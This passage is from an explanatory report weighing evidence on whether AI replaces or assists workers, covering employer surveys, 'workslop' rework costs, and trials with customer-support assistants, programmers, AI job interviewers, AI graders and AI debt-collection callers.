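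Other cuts really are due to AI, but companies make them before any AI is doing the work. Nita Chhinzer, who researches layoffs and management at the University of Guelph, told Canadian HR Reporter's *Are you sure you should be cutting those roles?* (2026) that companies were cutting jobs because they expected savings that had not arrived. If such a company rehires, its forecast was wrong, but the rehiring isn't evidence of how well a chatbot would have done the job.

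The Challenger figure can also be too low. It misses jobs that employers cut because of AI without saying so, and posts left empty when people leave, which is how Klarna and IBM did much of their shrinking. It would also miss work withdrawn from a contractor abroad.

Reversals are even harder to count, because the work may return under a new job title, through an agency or in another country. A payroll company could do better than any of these surveys by tracking teams that cut jobs and recording how many people each employed every month for the next two years. It would still need to find out why the jobs were cut.

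### Workslop

The most influential survey on correction covers workers who kept their jobs. Researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University reported it in *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Harvard Business Review* in September 2025. Workslop is AI-made work that looks finished but that the recipient must correct or complete, such as a tidy ten-page summary that omits the one figure a colleague asked for.

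The researchers asked 1,150 full-time employees in the United States whether they had received work that they believed was AI-generated and that looked complete but was unhelpful, poor or careless. Forty per cent said they had received some in the past month. These employees estimated that it made up 15.4% of the content they received at work, and that each incident took them an average of one hour and 56 minutes to deal with. About half also thought less of the sender's ability afterwards.

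From the time lost and the salaries that people reported, the researchers calculated a cost of $186 a month for each affected employee. They then scaled this up to a company with 10,000 staff:

10,000 employees × 41% affected × $186 × 12 months ≈ $9.2 million a year

That is the "over $9 million" reported in most news articles, and it works out to $915 per employee a year. If the average employee costs $45 an hour, this is about 1% of the wage bill, or 1.7 hours per employee per month. An AI tool that saved every employee half an hour a week would more than offset this.

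The survey's estimates don't fit together well. At $45 an hour, an incident of an hour and 56 minutes costs $87, so $186 a month means about two incidents. If two incidents are 15.4% of everything a person receives, that person receives only about 14 items a month, and many office workers receive more than that in a morning. Perhaps respondents counted only long documents when they estimated the percentage. They may also have remembered their worst incident when they estimated the time, in which case the true cost is lower.

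The survey also has no figure for how much time colleagues' careless reports wasted before ChatGPT, so it can't show how much of the loss is new. The recipients were guessing that AI was responsible. They may have blamed it for some bad work that people wrote, and they would not have noticed AI work good enough to pass as a person's. The total leaves out any time the sender saved. If a manager saves three hours on a report and a colleague spends two hours repairing it, the company is still an hour ahead.

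The survey nevertheless estimates the rework done in other departments, which company figures would miss. With the better AI tools of late 2026, a typical document should need less correction. But people can also send far more documents, and a better model's draft will still leave out a phone call that the sender forgot to mention.

### Saved time that goes into correction

*Beyond Productivity* (2026), from the personnel and finance software company Workday, drew on a survey of 3,200 employees and leaders who used AI. About 85% said AI saved them one to seven hours a week. Workday estimated that nearly 40% of the time saved went on correcting errors, rewriting text and checking the output.

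Workday calls all of this time rework, but part of it is spent on review. A company could cut review time by checking less, at some risk. Time spent correcting errors falls only when the AI makes fewer mistakes or people give it more suitable tasks.

Taken at face value, the estimate still implies that AI saves time overall, since someone who saves five hours and spends two on corrections gains three. The loss could be smaller than Workday estimates, because workers who say that AI saves them three hours a week may already have subtracted the time spent fixing its work, and Workday would then be subtracting it a second time. The loss could also be larger, because workers are unlikely to know about errors that someone else found and fixed.

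Neither survey measured correction time where AI had replaced someone. The remaining staff then have to make the corrections, and they may never have done the job themselves. The most common complaint in Careerminds' survey, made by 54.6%, was that the technology needed more human oversight than expected. In Robert Half's, 38% of the managers who reinstated roles said the same. A third of the employers in Human Resources Director's list also mentioned burnout or strain among the remaining staff. Many companies therefore probably underestimated review time, but none of these answers gives a number of hours for the net-saving formula.

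### What the sponsors sell

Orgvue, Careerminds, Robert Half and SHL sell personnel services or software, and they stand to gain if employers believe they dismissed the wrong people. BetterUp sells coaching, which companies might buy to improve how their staff use AI. Workday sells AI tools and personnel software, so it has reasons both to praise AI and to warn that companies need help with it.

A survey's sponsor can get the result it wants without inventing answers, by choosing whom to ask, offering "selective changes" as an answer and counting it as regret, or combining break-even cases with losses in the headline. The percentages for each answer are therefore more useful than the headlines, and a survey that doesn't publish them deserves little weight.

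Even so, the employer surveys are reasonable evidence that partial reversals are common. The managers who answered had often made the cuts themselves or worked for the people who did, so they had some reason to hide mistakes. Yet about a third of the managers Robert Half surveyed admitted to reinstating roles. But most of Careerminds' respondents said that AI had successfully replaced some of the jobs. An employer that dismisses 100 people, finds that AI can do the work of 70 and rehires 30 would count as a reversal in these surveys, although it has replaced most of the workers.

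McKinsey's result is a useful contrast because the firm advises companies on adopting AI and has little to gain from showing that AI's effects are small. In 2025, 32% of its respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount over the next year, but in 2026 14% reported a reduction. In the 2026 survey, 39% expected a reduction in the coming year. They may be overestimating again, but AI has also become much better since the 2025 survey.

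## Controlled experiments: people working with AI help

Researchers can measure how much time AI saves by giving it to some people, or for some tasks, and comparing the results, whereas workers who answer surveys have to guess. Most of these trials found that people worked faster with AI, though a well-known trial with programmers found that they worked more slowly. A person still did the task in all of the trials, so they are only indirect evidence about replacing workers.

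### Writers, consultants and the jagged frontier

In one of the first trials, published in 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang studied professionals who used ChatGPT for writing tasks. According to *Generative AI in Action*, ChatGPT made them faster and improved their texts, and the weaker writers benefited most.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants some tasks that suited the AI of the time and one chosen because it was beyond the AI's ability. Consultants with AI did better than those without it on the suitable tasks, but gave more wrong answers on the other one. The researchers called the boundary between the two kinds of task the "jagged frontier" because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it. For example, a chatbot of 2023 might summarise a long contract well but miscount its clauses.

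The AI's answers look equally polished whether or not it can do the task well, so someone who has just accepted ten good ones has little reason to suspect the eleventh. AI has improved so much since 2023 that the task on which it misled the consultants doesn't show what a current model gets wrong. But as the AI's abilities change, what workers have learned about its weak spots also goes out of date.

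### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 workers who provided technical support to businesses. Their employer introduced an AI assistant to different workers at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who did not have it yet. This is weaker than random assignment, because managers may have had reasons for choosing who got it first.

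With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers became faster and did better work. The most experienced and skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. In a first draft, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) put the gain at 34% for novices and low-skilled workers and 14% on average. They also found that fewer workers left, which saves a firm money on hiring and training.

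If each worker resolves 15% more problems per hour, the same number of problems takes 13% fewer hours. A firm with 1,000 support workers and no extra customers could then manage with about 870, even though a person still handles every case.

Alibaba ran a larger, randomised trial with support workers who had been in the job for less than a year. For four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 of them had an assistant based on the company's Qwen language models, and another 3,045 worked without it. They dealt with returns, refunds and deliveries, and only with customers whose problem a simpler chatbot had failed to solve. The assistant suggested what the problem was and how to solve it, and the worker could send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

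The researchers estimated two effects. The effect of access is the difference between everyone who was offered the assistant and everyone who wasn't. It includes the 18% of workers who were offered the assistant and never used it. The effect of use is the change that would result if a worker went from using the assistant in none of a day's chats to all of them.

| Measure | Average | Effect of access | Effect of use in every chat |
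|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of chat | 466 seconds | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.46 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Ratings of 1 or 2 | 35% | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Customer returned within three days | 38% | 0 | 0 |

The researchers used the random assignment of access to estimate the effect of using the assistant. Comparing chats where workers used a suggestion with chats where they didn't would not isolate that effect, because newer and lower-rated workers used the assistant more, and everyone used it less when they were busy. Access led workers to use suggestions in about a quarter of their chats, so if access matters only through use, the effect of using suggestions in every chat is about four times the effect of access. The researchers checked that assumption on the workers who never used the assistant, and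 found that having it on the screen made no difference to them.

The effect of access is the more realistic figure for a manager because it includes workers who ignore the tool. Access shortened a chat of nearly eight minutes by about five seconds. The labour saved could be somewhat larger or smaller, because workers handled between two and three chats at once and spent part of each one waiting for the customer.

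The assistant had no measured effect on repeat contacts. With 2.56 million chats, the trial was large enough to make a change of more than about 0.4 percentage points unlikely. The researchers point out that the assistant did not change what workers were allowed to do. Customers whose refunds fell outside the rules were still refused, though faster and perhaps more courteously.

### Why Alibaba's best workers got worse

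The effects differed greatly between workers. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points among the fifth of workers with the lowest earlier ratings and lowered them by 0.28 points among the fifth with the highest. Customers of the highest-rated fifth also became slightly more likely, by 0.9 percentage points, to return with the same problem within three days.

The researchers think the assistant disrupted the way the best workers handled several chats at once. It helped with the opening of a conversation, so it may have led them to start on another customer's problem while the first customer was still waiting for a solution. Half of the top workers' switches were to chats in their opening stage. Workers in the top fifth who used the assistant spent about 27% more time away from a given chat and took 9% longer to reply in total. The delays came after the opening stage, and the extra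 repeat contacts came mostly within ten minutes, which is consistent with customers giving up waiting.

The researchers also tested other explanations. The best workers did not get noticeably different problems or worse suggestions, and they did not take longer to decide whether to use a suggestion. They used the assistant in 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the bottom fifth, so heavy reliance on it is an unlikely explanation. The increase in time spent away is only weakly significant, and the researchers describe their evidence as consistent with disruption rather than proof of it.

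The estimated effects on the lowest- and highest-rated workers look too large. Customers rated only about 15% of chats, so some workers were in the bottom fifth through bad luck and would have risen without any help. Comparing them with similarly ranked workers who had no assistant should remove this effect. But the bottom fifth's average rating rose by 0.80 points, from 2.18 to 2.98, and the researchers attribute 0.81 points to the assistant, so none of the rise is attributed to luck. Their estimate also implies that a top worker who used the assistant in every chat would lose 1.5 points from a rating of about 4, which is hard to believe because the tool mainly suggests a diagnosis.

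Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that quality declined among the best workers, but only slightly, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

### Programmers who felt faster and were slower

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of 16 experienced programmers, run between February and June 2025 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The programmers listed real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 tasks, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

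The programmers recorded how long each task took, including any changes a colleague asked for when reviewing the code. Counting those changes makes the times comparable, because these projects have high standards and reviewers would have sent bad code back. Quality was similar with and without AI.

Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%.

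Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but also spent time writing instructions, waiting for output and reading it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Some said the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had gained over five years on a project, such as why the code was arranged in a certain way.

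With only 16 people in the study, the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to new projects or to programmers who don't know the code. Larger trials with earlier tools had found gains. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) describes three field experiments by Cui and colleagues, in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks with AI help, with larger gains for the less experienced. Becker and colleagues object that the number of finished tasks can rise if AI leads people to divide their work into smaller pieces. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the tools were different and AI could easily have helped a junior programmer while slowing down someone who knew a million lines of code well.

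Some of the programmers said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why they felt faster, although METR found no clear evidence that this explained the slowdown. An experiment at Microsoft Research suggests that how easy work feels is a poor guide to its quality. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 people write two briefs with AI. For the first brief, half of them had to use on-screen controls to state their goal and break the task into parts before the AI wrote a draft. This group wrote better briefs than the other group, both with the controls and on the second brief, when the controls were gone. Yet they rated the AI as less helpful and more demanding than the other group did, so a firm that relied on staff ratings to choose between the two versions would probably have picked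 the worse one.

People can also be right about their speed and still overestimate what they gained. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a day, but without AI would never have thought the chart worth a day's work. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains. Only two had published work that it could inspect, and it was confident that both had exaggerated.

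### Trials with newer tools

A programmer who took part in the 2025 trial predicted that its result would soon be out of date, and wrote in the post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that anyone still citing it three months later would be making a mistake. The post also describes a weakness in the trial, which let participants choose which tasks to submit. The programmer held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

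The same problem was much worse in METR's second trial, which began in August 2025. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) judged that the trial's data gave an unreliable signal. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the original programmers and by 4% for the new ones, but neither estimate rules out no effect. For the original group, the true effect could be anywhere from a 38% cut to a 9% increase.

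These figures probably understate the benefit of AI. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without it, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

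A few such tasks can greatly change the result. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI cuts the total by 47%, from 38 hours to 20. If the programmer withholds the tenth task from the trial, AI will appear to make no difference.

Programmers had also begun running several AI agents at once and doing other work while they waited, so they could no longer say exactly how long a task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data could not show by how much.

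Later measurements avoid some of these problems but introduce others. METR (2026) collected 5,305 records of work that seven of its technical staff did with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, in January 2026. It then had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By this measure, Claude Code cut the time needed by a factor of about 1.5 to 13. The result covers only tasks for which staff had chosen to use the agent, and it depends on the model's estimates because nobody did the tasks without AI.

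The most recent trial, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), had no group working without AI. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster, and participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This gain comes on top of whatever effect Opus 4.6 already had. The trial was a pilot with only one task, but because everyone did that task, nobody could withhold tasks that suited AI. The slowdown found in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what programmers can do with the tools of late 2026.

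METR also studied a whole company, spending 11 weeks on Anthropic, the maker of Claude. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic's staff are also among the most skilled users of AI anywhere, so a typical firm should expect a smaller gain.

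### Checking less as the tools improve

A better AI makes fewer mistakes, but its users may also catch fewer of them. In an experiment with recruiters, Dell'Acqua found that people often made less effort when the AI was better, and called this "falling asleep at the wheel". Kewenig and colleagues review other research with similar findings. Office workers with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking, and across several studies people adopted AI output with little scrutiny while becoming more confident in themselves.

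In theory, even a careful reviewer should check less when the AI improves or the backlog grows. Checking less becomes a mistake when the remaining errors justify more checking. People can easily make this mistake without noticing, because an error they miss looks to them like a correct answer.

Alibaba's trial is one of the few to show how well workers sorted good suggestions from bad ones. Workers recorded the type of problem at the end of each chat, so the researchers could check whether the AI's diagnosis had matched. Workers in the bottom fifth used the suggestion in 40.4% of chats when it matched and in 37.0% when it didn't. In the top fifth the figures were 19.7% and 15.5%. Workers seem to have done little to filter out wrong diagnoses, though the categories are crude and a suggestion in the wrong category may still have contained a useful sentence. Over the four weeks they also sent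 more suggestions unedited, while the share they edited before sending stayed about the same.

If the person using the AI doesn't catch a mistake, somebody else may have to. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports data that the software company Faros collected from 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual developers were getting more done, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than output. Faros had no control group, and teams that produce more code may have been taking on riskier projects. But the pattern is what one would expect if programmers were passing on code they hadn't read closely.

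People who work with AI may also lose the ability to check its work. Kewenig and colleagues mention research in which doctors became worse at detecting disease after working with AI, and a workplace where gains at first hid a decline in expert judgement. The evidence is mixed, and most of it comes from students. In one study, people who practised with AI-written examples made less effort but later wrote better cover letters without help. A firm can't learn from a trial of a few weeks whether its own staff's skills will improve or decline.

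### Does help for novices make experts unnecessary?

Some managers could be tempted to conclude from the customer-support trials that, if AI raises novices towards the level of experts, a firm could dismiss the experts and keep cheaper novices with an AI assistant.

The trials give only partial support to the first half of that argument. At Alibaba, the assistant halved the gap between the bottom and top fifths of workers, but the bottom fifth still had an average rating of 2.98, compared with 3.85 for the top fifth, whose ratings had declined. The novices improved in ratings and speed, but their customers came back only as often as before. Alibaba's top workers were also not experts in the usual sense, since the average participant had been in the job for four months. On complex tasks, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found mixed evidence about whether more or less skilled workers benefit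 more.

The assistant may also depend on the experts it seems to make unnecessary. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs that it spreads the practices of abler workers to newer ones. Suppose an experienced worker at the kitchen shop discovers that a new coffee machine that seems broken will work once the customer pushes the water tank in properly. An assistant trained on her chats can give every novice the same advice. If the shop had dismissed her before the machine went on sale, the chats would contain only refunds, and the assistant would learn to offer those instead.

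This is a reason to keep some experts, but the shop may not need many. Once one person has found the trick with the water tank, a hundred novices can use it. The shop could also get it from the manufacturer, and a current model might suggest it without access to the shop's chats. How many experts a firm needs depends on how often new problems appear, which none of these trials measured.

The results could equally be an argument for replacing the novices. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that novices' gains on simple tasks may come from "passive pasting", in which workers submit the AI's output without changing it. At Alibaba, workers sent about four in five of the suggestions they used without editing them. If novices add nothing to the answers, a firm may see no reason to keep paying them, but if it replaces them it will have to find its future experts elsewhere.

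But a firm can't tell from an assistance trial what would happen if it removed the worker. Suppose an assistant drafts 100 replies. The worker sends 50 of them, of which 48 are right. The other 50 look doubtful, so she writes her own replies instead, although 25 of those drafts were right. Customers who received an AI draft got a correct answer 96% of the time, but if the firm dismissed the worker and sent every draft, only 73% of the answers would be correct. The Alibaba workers filtered suggestions weakly, which suggests the gap would be smaller in practice. But they used no suggestion in nearly four out of five chats, and nobody tested what would have happened if the AI had answered those customers.

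A trial of people working with AI can also make the AI look worse than it would be alone. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial lost time writing instructions, waiting for the AI and reading its output. A firm would avoid much of that if the AI could finish the task without them, but in early 2025 it mostly couldn't. In a preliminary test on some of the same projects, METR found that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a task right without help but typically left out documentation and important tests, so a programmer still had to complete the work.

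## Field experiments: AI doing the job in place of a person

A few companies have randomly assigned tasks involving real customers, job applicants or borrowers to AI instead of a person. These experiments are the most direct evidence on substitution. None tests complete replacement, because the companies kept their staff, and people usually supervised the AI, took over when it failed or made the final decision.

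### Alibaba's customer service agent

Alibaba's randomised trial of August 2024 compared support workers who supervised an AI agent with others who worked without it. The agent took only standardised problems, which made up 5.8% of all chats. A worker could watch each of these conversations and take over at any time. A monitoring program also called the worker in if a question went beyond the agent's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated.

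Wang and colleagues estimated the effects on the chats the AI agent could take and on the rest, which people still handled from start to finish.

| Change compared with workers who had no agent | Chats suitable for AI | Chats left to people | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of chat | −15% | −2% | −3% |
| Repeat contact within seven days | +2.3 points (unclear) | No clear change | No clear change |
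| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | −0.41 | +0.09 | No clear change |

A drop of 0.41 is large when the average rating is 3.57. The rise in repeat contact could be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a rise of about five points. The rise was also statistically significant when the researchers compared workers hour by hour instead of day by day. The evidence that the agent solved as many problems as people did is therefore weaker than the trial's main result suggests.

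People had to take over 65% of the chats that Alibaba had picked as suitable for the agent. The agent finished the other 35% alone, or about 2% of all chats. The researchers sorted the agent's 11,069 chats by how they went and compared each kind with similar chats from workers who had no agent.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
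| The agent finished alone | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| The program called in a worker for a technical problem | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| The program called in a worker for a frustrated customer | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| A worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

The paper describes the first reduction in length as 64.6%, but that is a difference in logarithms, which corresponds to 48%.

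About two-thirds of the overall fall in ratings came from chats that the AI agent finished alone. Those customers came back no more often than usual, so Wang and colleagues think they disliked how the agent communicated rather than the solutions it gave. If so, a newer model that communicates better could reverse much of the fall.

The second table is less reliable than the first because Alibaba randomly chose which workers got the agent, but not which customers became frustrated. The researchers matched the chats on 12 characteristics of the customer, worker and conversation, but couldn't match them on the customer's patience. Some people who lost their temper with the agent would have lost it with a person too, so the agent probably did less harm than the −0.93 suggests. The chats it finished alone weren't randomly chosen either, and were probably easier than average, which would exaggerate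 the time it saved on them.

### Why angry customers were harder to rescue

When the agent met a technical problem it couldn't handle, the worker usually took over early, while the customer was still fairly calm. The chat took longer than if a person had handled it from the start, but the customer was just as satisfied. The program detected frustration much later. The averages imply that frustrated customers had about seven exchanges with the agent before a worker took over, compared with about three for customers with a technical problem.

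The workers also seem to have tried less hard with these customers. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 after a technical problem. They asked for less information and offered fewer solutions, although they showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put less effort into a conversation they think is already lost. This is plausible, but the difference is only about one message, and some customers may have left sooner.

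Pay may also have affected how hard the workers tried. For chats left to people, Alibaba multiplied a worker's pay by a bonus for quality. For chats suitable for AI, it seems to have paid by volume alone, whoever did the work. A supervisor therefore had little financial reason to spend ten minutes calming a customer down. Pay can't explain why workers tried harder with technical problems, since those chats paid the same. Still, a firm that wants workers to rescue chats well should probably reward them for it.

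Early intervention seems to work better. When workers stepped in on their own judgement, ratings fell about half as much as when the program called them in for a frustrated customer, and repeat contact may have fallen. But the workers may have picked chats where they thought they could help. Alibaba could test whether earlier intervention improves results by making the program more sensitive to frustration for a random half of its workers.

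The agent also had an indirect benefit. Workers who supervised it switched away from their other chats slightly less often, and customers in those chats gave higher ratings. The improvement was small, but these chats were 94% of the total, so it offset the much larger drop in ratings on the agent's own chats. Gans and Goldfarb's model predicts this kind of benefit, which a firm would probably lose if it dismissed workers in proportion to the agent's workload.

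Alibaba could instead have assigned specialists to supervise the agent full time. Specialists might notice customers' frustration sooner, but Wang and colleagues warn that these workers would spend their days with angry customers and gradually lose touch with ordinary cases. The trial didn't test this arrangement. The researchers also couldn't track customers for long, because Alibaba gave the agent to all of its workers the day after the trial ended, which left no comparison group.

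### Job interviews

The recruitment company PSG Global Solutions hires call-centre workers in the Philippines for large American and European firms. From March to June 2025 it randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) analyses the results.

The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI. It followed the same guide as the recruiters, with up to 14 topics such as work experience, willingness to work shifts and distance from the office, and it could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of English and reasoning. A recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to offer a job.

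| Share of all applications | Recruiter interviewed (13,557) | AI interviewed (40,103) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |

For every 1,000 applications, the AI interviews led to about ten more new workers (66 instead of 56), even though the system failed in 7% of interviews and another 5% of applicants refused to continue.

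People who accepted an offer after an AI interview were 6% more likely to be employed a month later because more of them turned up for the job. Of those who started, 82% in both groups were still there a month later. The AI therefore did not find people who stayed longer once they had started, although Jabarian suggested in Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025) that the 6% difference showed it was better at detecting people likely to stay.

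The result still favors the AI. The extra workers hired after AI interviews didn't leave sooner, which suggests that recruiters hadn't simply lowered their standards. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report that workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

### Why the AI interviews led to more offers

Jabarian and Henkel think the AI did better because it collected information more consistently. When dozens of recruiters each interview in their own way, one may forget to ask about night shifts and another may spend most of the call on the applicant's last job. Whoever makes the decision then has to compare applicants on different information. The AI covered at least 10 of the 14 topics in half of its interviews, while recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs.

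Another cause of that difference is that recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant failed to meet a requirement, while the AI did this in 7%. Ending an interview early saves time if the applicant can't do the job, but the recruiter may not learn, for example, that an applicant who lives two hours away is planning to move.

The trial also changed two things at once. The AI replaced the recruiter as interviewer, and the recruiter then judged applicants without having interviewed them. A recruiter who has just sat through an awkward phone call might be harsher than one who reads the transcript. To separate the two effects, PSG would have needed another group in which one recruiter interviewed and a different one decided.

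The recruiters' behaviour only partly supports the idea that the AI gave them better information. They scored its interviews higher than their own, at 2.01 out of 3 compared with 1.90. But when they decided whom to hire, they gave the interview score less weight than usual and relied more on the English test. They may have been wrong to distrust the AI's interviews, or they may have lacked information that doesn't appear in a transcript.

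Most recruiters had not expected the AI to improve results. Jabarian said in the podcast that none of them believed it could do as well as they did, but in the paper's survey only 36% expected fewer offers after AI interviews, while 49% expected about the same number and 15% expected more.

### What the interviews cost

The AI could call applicants sooner, but applicants then waited longer for recruiters to decide. Among people hired after a telephone interview, the typical wait between interview and offer was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days with a recruiter. The time from application to first day was 22 days instead of 19, although the difference could be due to chance. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* says recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews. But the study measured calendar days, so most of the extra time may have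 been waiting rather than work.

Jabarian and Henkel estimated that an interview in a low-wage country like the Philippines cost $2.48 with a recruiter and $1.30 with a cheap AI system. If the system cost $10,000 to set up, it would break even after about 8,500 interviews. At $3.03 per interview, the highest AI price they considered, it would never break even. In a high-wage country, where an interview with a recruiter cost $6.37, the cheap system would break even after fewer than 2,000 interviews.

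These are rough estimates, not figures from PSG's accounts, and they leave out the time recruiters need to review interviews they didn't conduct. If a review took half as much paid time as an interview, it would cost about $1.24, more than the $1.18 saved per interview. But ten extra hires may be worth more to a recruitment company than the $1,180 saved on 1,000 interviews.

Applicants interviewed by the AI were about as likely to recommend the company as those interviewed by a recruiter, though they found the conversation less natural. Fewer said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender (3.3%, compared with 6.0%). These answers come from a survey that only 14% of those invited completed. When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI, perhaps because it was available at any hour. Those who picked a recruiter had somewhat higher test scores, so a company that offered only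 AI interviews might put off a few of its better candidates.

The trial supports letting AI conduct a structured interview for an entry-level job, but it didn't test letting AI decide whom to hire. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) reviewed 40 works on AI in recruitment and found none that established that AI could safely make the final decision.

The researchers registered the trial reported in *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025) the day before it began, which made it harder to choose flattering outcomes afterwards. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG in August 2025, after the trial.

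### AI as the judge of people's work

A company could also automate the judging that PSG left to its recruiters. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) tested how this affects the people being judged. In November 2024 they paid 208 online workers in the United States to write captions for 20 photographs. They told about half that a person would grade the captions and the others that ChatGPT would. Both groups earned a dollar for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its photograph.

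The workers who expected ChatGPT to grade them wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters instead of 229, in slightly less time. They pasted text into 20% of their captions, compared with 10%, which suggests that more of them were getting help from AI or other tools. Among captions of equal length, theirs were worse by 12.1% to 20.5% of a standard deviation, depending on who or what graded them and how. A drop of that size would move an average caption from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd to 45th.

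The result depends on comparing captions of equal length. Without that adjustment, the human graders slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT, giving them 5.07 points out of nine against 4.97 for those written for a person. The graders gave about one extra point per 100 characters, so the 22 extra characters in the captions written for ChatGPT added about 0.22 points, which more than made up for the weaker writing. ChatGPT gave higher scores to the captions written for a person, with or without the adjustment. An employer who wants detailed captions might therefore see no loss, while one who wants short captions would get worse work.

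Almog and colleagues think some people try harder for a human reader because a person's approval means more to them. Workers with a human grader said they would feel happier about a high score, though the difference was modest. Someone who writes 20 captions for a stranger has little reason to care what that stranger thinks, so the effect could be larger in an office where the reader is the worker's manager.

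ChatGPT graded everything for $11.67, plus a day of programming, while three graduate students cost $6,480. Even if a firm needed only one human grader, the AI would cost less than 1% as much. But a small decline in quality could outweigh this saving if the work being graded is expensive, because a manager spends far less time judging a report than the staff spend writing it.

### Debt collectors

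Debt collectors have to persuade people to do something they would rather avoid, whereas people who talk to an AI in customer service or a job interview usually want something from the company. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines a Chinese online lender that used AI callers to collect debts in about 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

Every month the lender split a random tenth of newly overdue debts above 300 yuan (about $42) into two groups. People called the borrowers in one group from the start. In the other, AI made the calls for the first five days and people took over on the sixth. By the fifth day, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than people had. The gap between the groups shrank to two points by the tenth day and 0.8 points by the thirtieth, but it hardly narrowed over the following 11 months.

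Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also one to two percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments. A first call from an inexperienced person had no such lasting effect, because later callers made up the difference within days. The AI was especially bad at getting promises to pay. In the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to make the AI such a promise, and those who did were more likely to break it. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to keep a promise to a machine.

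During the study the lender upgraded its AI, and the new version collected three points more in the first five days. The people who took over then collected three points less, because the new AI had already recovered money that they would otherwise have collected. A manager who looked only at the AI's results would have seen clear progress, although the company had collected no more money in total.

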